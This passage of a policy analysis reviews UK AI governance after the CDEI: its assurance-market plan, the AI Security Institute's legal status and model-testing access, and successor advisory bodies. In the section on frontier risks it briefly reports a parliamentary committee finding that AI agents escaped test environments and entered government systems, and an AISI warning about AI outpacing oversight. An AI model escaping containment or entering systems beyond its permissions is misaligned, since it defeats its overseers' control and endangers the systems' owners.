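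General surveys are not much help either. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported on a poll of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta. Only 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. Few respondents are likely to have seen an ATRS record, so the poll doesn't show that the standard has failed. But it does suggest that the standard is still far from changing the public's mind, if ministers expect it to do that. Gavin Freeguard, a policy researcher who supports the ATRS, told the Open Government Partnership that it was "not sufficient in earning trust" and that the government also needed to ask communities what limits they wanted on AI.

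### The market for AI assurance

The CDEI's most ambitious idea was to create an industry that would check AI systems. In July 2021 it wrote that there was no agreed way to assess whether an AI system was fair or safe, and that organisations using these systems often lacked consistent information about how well they worked. It took accountancy and cyber security as its models, and in December 2021 it published a roadmap for building a similar market for checking AI.

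In this market, regulators and standards bodies would decide what a system has to achieve, and the company that makes or uses it would hire an independent firm to test, audit or certify it against those requirements. Customers and regulators, who usually can't inspect the system themselves, would rely on the firm's findings. Regulators would keep their powers but would not have to examine every system, which suited a country that had decided against a single AI regulator. The CDEI did not expect all of this to happen by itself, so it called for common standards, an accountable profession of assurers, and regulations clear enough for an auditor to check compliance.

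Roberts and colleagues praised this work but also warned about ethics washing, in which a company uses a show of ethical checks to avoid real ones. This could happen because a company normally chooses and pays the firm that checks its system, and if the check is voluntary it can keep a bad result to itself. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but they work under company law and can lose their right to practise, while AI assurers had no comparable profession in 2021.

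In November 2024 DSIT estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance, employed more than 12,000 people and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of these firms specialised in assurance, and the rest included firms that also had other lines of business.

DSIT published another roadmap in September 2025, after breaking up the CDEI's successor. The roadmap kept the plan for a market of independent assurers and concentrated on their quality, because buyers could not easily tell good assurance from bad. DSIT promised an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts who would draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards professional certification. Progress had been slow, since the CDEI had asked for an accountable profession almost four years earlier, but ministers were still following the CDEI's plan.

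The CDEI probably deserves only a small part of the credit for the growth of the AI assurance market. It noted in 2021 that a range of companies were already starting to sell these services. Since then, the boom in generative AI has given far more organisations systems to check, and many firms that sell in Europe now have a legal reason to check theirs under the EU's AI Act. DSIT's estimate of the market's size can't show how large it would have been without the roadmap. The centre has a better claim to have shaped government policy, since Conservative and Labour ministers both adopted its approach, although neither made assurance compulsory for AI companies in general.

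## Lessons drawn for the AI Security Institute and UK AI governance

When ministers closed the CDEI's board in September 2023, they had already given the newer Frontier AI Taskforce a budget of £100 million to study the risks of the most advanced AI models. The CDEI had reported an annual budget of £4.5 million two years earlier. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025.

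Former CDEI insiders made the most direct comparison when they spoke to The Record that September, though they compared the centre with the taskforce because AISI didn't exist yet. They mainly objected to the taskforce's choice of risks. Some later arguments about AISI also fit the CDEI's history, but the people making them may not have had the CDEI in mind. Lord Tarassenko, for example, warned in 2026 that ministers could redirect AISI at will, without mentioning that they had done this to the CDEI. The parallel is reasonable, but AISI does different work, mostly testing AI models.

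### Should AISI have a basis in law?

AISI has no statutory footing, so ministers can change its purpose or close it as easily as they could the CDEI. But it is much better resourced. The AI minister told Parliament in October 2026 that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, about three times the CDEI's entire staff in spring 2024 (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The latest Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million for testing frontier AI, AI-based cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI will get only part of this money, and the announcement did not say how much.

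AI companies voluntarily let AISI test their models, often before release. The minister Baroness Lloyd said in a Lords debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), that AISI had tested more than 30 models by June 2026 and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Tarassenko said in the same debate that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing.

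That September, AISI learned that it could not rely on its access without the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite press reports that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government "to retain access", which understated the disruption.

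Labour ministers once planned a law on the most powerful models, which would have been an obvious place to give AISI legal powers. In June, Lord Watson, a Labour peer, reminded the Lords that the 2024 King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, had included this commitment, and he asked why the government had dropped it. Lloyd answered that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, by regulators who know each sector. This explains why the government did not want one law for every use of AI, but it is a weaker answer on frontier models, because Watson was worried about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model.

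Tarassenko wanted Parliament to make AISI an independent statutory body that would test advanced AI and advise both the government and Parliament. He drafted a private member's bill to do this, but it did not come up in the ballot that decides which of these bills get debating time. He argued that a future government might share the current US president's view of AI governance and "could decide overnight to repurpose it or even shut it down altogether". The CDEI's history supports this concern, although its decline took more than three years. Ministers have since moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, but its testing has continued.

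The best argument for leaving AISI inside government is that it can get a prime minister's attention quickly. On 29 November 2026 it sent Andy Burnham a letter on the risks of AI systems that build their successors. He read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI had warned, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI systems could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham published the letter, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards. By contrast, the CDEI waited 17 months for a response to its review of online targeting.

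AISI's leaders have also worked unusually closely with ministers. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). A person with both jobs can show the prime minister a test result without first writing to a department. But she may find it harder to criticise the prime minister's policy in public, and outsiders can't easily tell whether she has held back. Roberts and colleagues had a similar worry about the CDEI's partnerships.

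This influence could disappear if a prime minister lost interest, as former insiders thought ministers had in the CDEI. AISI has done better so far, surviving two changes of prime minister and one of governing party. Lord Harper, a Conservative, praised it in June as something his party had set up and Labour had kept, and Burnham credited Rishi Sunak with founding it. But all three prime ministers wanted Britain to lead on AI safety or security, so AISI has not yet faced the kind of government Tarassenko described.

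A statutory footing would not have prevented the 17-day loss of access either, because it would protect AISI from British ministers but not from the White House. AISI would also need a legal right to test models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists the lack of such a right as one of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The committee also points out that AISI "is not a regulator" and that no public body can block the release of a model it considers dangerous. However, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company under pressure from its own government might delay its British release.

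Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in a September letter that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He went slightly further in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), promising to "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November Burnham called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. But he was proposing principles for an international agreement, and asked the companies to cooperate in the meantime.

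### Frontier risks and AI already in use

In 2023, the insiders complained mainly about the government's priorities. Ian Hogarth, the investor who led the Frontier AI Taskforce, had warned in the Financial Times that spring against a race to build "God-like AI". He thought it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up governments and the public. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair of the CDEI's board, appeared beside Hogarth before a Lords committee that September. Lawrence told The Record that Hogarth's framing was misleading, because even people who accepted the idea of such AI still had to ask, "What pragmatically do you need to do about it now?"

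Another former board member said the taskforce was focusing on generative AI and on longer-term security issues that it had "yet to really define", while the CDEI had worked on tools that organisations were already using. The Record gave as examples software that predicts welfare fraud or analyses convictions for sexual crimes. It also noted that national authorities already covered two of the taskforce's main concerns, cyber attacks and biological threats.

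Events since then have strengthened Hogarth's case. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from test environments and entered government systems. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Frontier models can also help defenders. In two pilots, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, according to Narayan. A government that had waited for these problems before hiring specialists would have been badly prepared, and existing cyber security authorities would still have needed somebody to test the models.

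Lawrence's side also has a good case, because ordinary uses of AI are harming people now and they have few ways to complain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. People often don't know that an organisation has used AI in a decision about them. Testing a frontier model before release would not reveal most of these problems, because they depend on the data an organisation uses and what it does with the system's output. Some of the systems may not contain a frontier model.

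The law Labour first planned would have done little about this. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, a witness said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal even with systems such as ChatGPT.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, made the opposite complaint, that the government's advisory bodies had missed the rise of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. It mainly criticised the AI Council, a separate group of outside advisers, so the complaint is weak evidence about the CDEI in particular. But it does fit one weakness of the role ministers gave the centre in 2021, since a body that works mostly on current government priorities is poorly placed to warn ministers about something they haven't noticed.

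Hogarth and Lawrence disagreed less than this suggests. Lawrence asked what regulators and governments should do next, and even a correct forecast of AI's capabilities doesn't answer that. Three years later, the committee's list of ten gaps showed that Parliament was still working on his question, this time for frontier models. The government also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk, since the CDEI's whole budget was tiny compared with the taskforce's.

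### Who does the CDEI's former job?

No single body has taken over the CDEI's original remit. Its closest successor as a source of outside advice on AI in public services is the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met on 2 March 2026. The panel's chair, Jeni Tennison, is the executive director of Connected by Data, which campaigns for public participation in decisions about data. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists 14 other outside members, including people from the Trades Union Congress, Lloyds Banking Group, the Local Government Association and Mumsnet. Another member is Neil Lawrence, who chaired the CDEI board that the government closed two and a half years before the panel first met.

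The panel's official goals include "constructive challenge and scrutiny" of the government's AI products. In June, *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) explained that in practice the panel was trying out three kinds of advice: to individual projects, to ministers on questions such as how to buy AI, and to GDS on spreading good practice. The panel had begun to advise on an AI tutoring programme and on Gov Voice, a tool that different public services could share. It had also noticed that public bodies found it hard to test chatbots without a set of questions with known good and bad answers.

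Tennison acknowledged that the panel "is not a governance body" and could not assure anyone that public bodies were using AI responsibly. It was a pilot that would end its first term with an independent report. Ministers attend its meetings, which should help its advice reach them, and GDS has said it will list the minutes of future meetings. But the panel has no statutory protection, and its published goals do not require ministers to reply to its advice. The CDEI's first board had a broader task because it was responsible for a centre that could carry out its own reviews of whole sectors.

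The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 made the panel's position less clear. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that the prime minister had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government, and that experts disagreed about the results. The Cabinet Office took charge of AI adoption across the civil service. If the panel stayed with GDS in the culture department, it now advises one department while another leads on much of its subject.

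Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to take on another part of the CDEI's work, developing a market for AI assurance. They suggest that AISI could make Inspect, its free software for testing models, the industry's standard tool, and help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK's national accreditation body would then certify the firms that met them. This would give the market some of the technical expertise that the CDEI lacked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit, and warn against overstretching its staff. They also trace the British assurance industry to AISI and the 2023 AI summit, although the CDEI had published its plan for the market almost two years before either.

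Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed the nearest equivalent to the CDEI's original regulatory role. His 2023 AI bill would create a statutory AI Authority. Holmes says in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* that the authority would coordinate regulators, find gaps in their coverage and monitor risks that cut across sectors. The GDS panel can't do this for the rest of the economy because it advises only on the government's own use of AI.

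On 4 June 2026 Holmes opened the Lords debate on whether Britain needed an AI law that covered every sector. Several peers agreed it did. Harper supported a short law that would make existing regulators apply common principles, but opposed a single AI regulator. Baroness Harding wanted a public commission first, like the one that led to Britain's law on embryo research. Lord Young argued that more rules would favour large companies that could afford compliance departments.

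Speaking for the government, Lloyd defended the existing system. She said regulators already understood the risks and markets in their own sectors, and ministers had written to 19 of them in January asking for plans to enable safe innovation with AI. Holmes then asked what would happen in an area with no competent regulator, and how people who encountered AI in health, tax and education could expect consistent treatment. Lloyd replied that all regulation had to balance consistency against other aims. Her approach makes good use of specialist knowledge, but asking each regulator for its own plan is a poor way to find problems outside all their remits. The Committee on Standards in Public Life had endorsed a role for the CDEI in 2020 partly for this reason.

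Some critics now want a body with enforcement powers rather than an adviser. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", and its chair, Alex Sobel, called in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) for a single regulator with enforcement powers. Earlier that month, the Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign group, had proposed an independent watchdog that could order audits and block the use of AI systems, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

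New powers would be of limited use without money and staff. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that regulators made this point to the human rights committee in February and asked for more funding and closer cooperation. At least 13 regulators already had responsibilities for AI. An AI Authority with the CDEI's budget would probably struggle to help them much, whatever its legal status.
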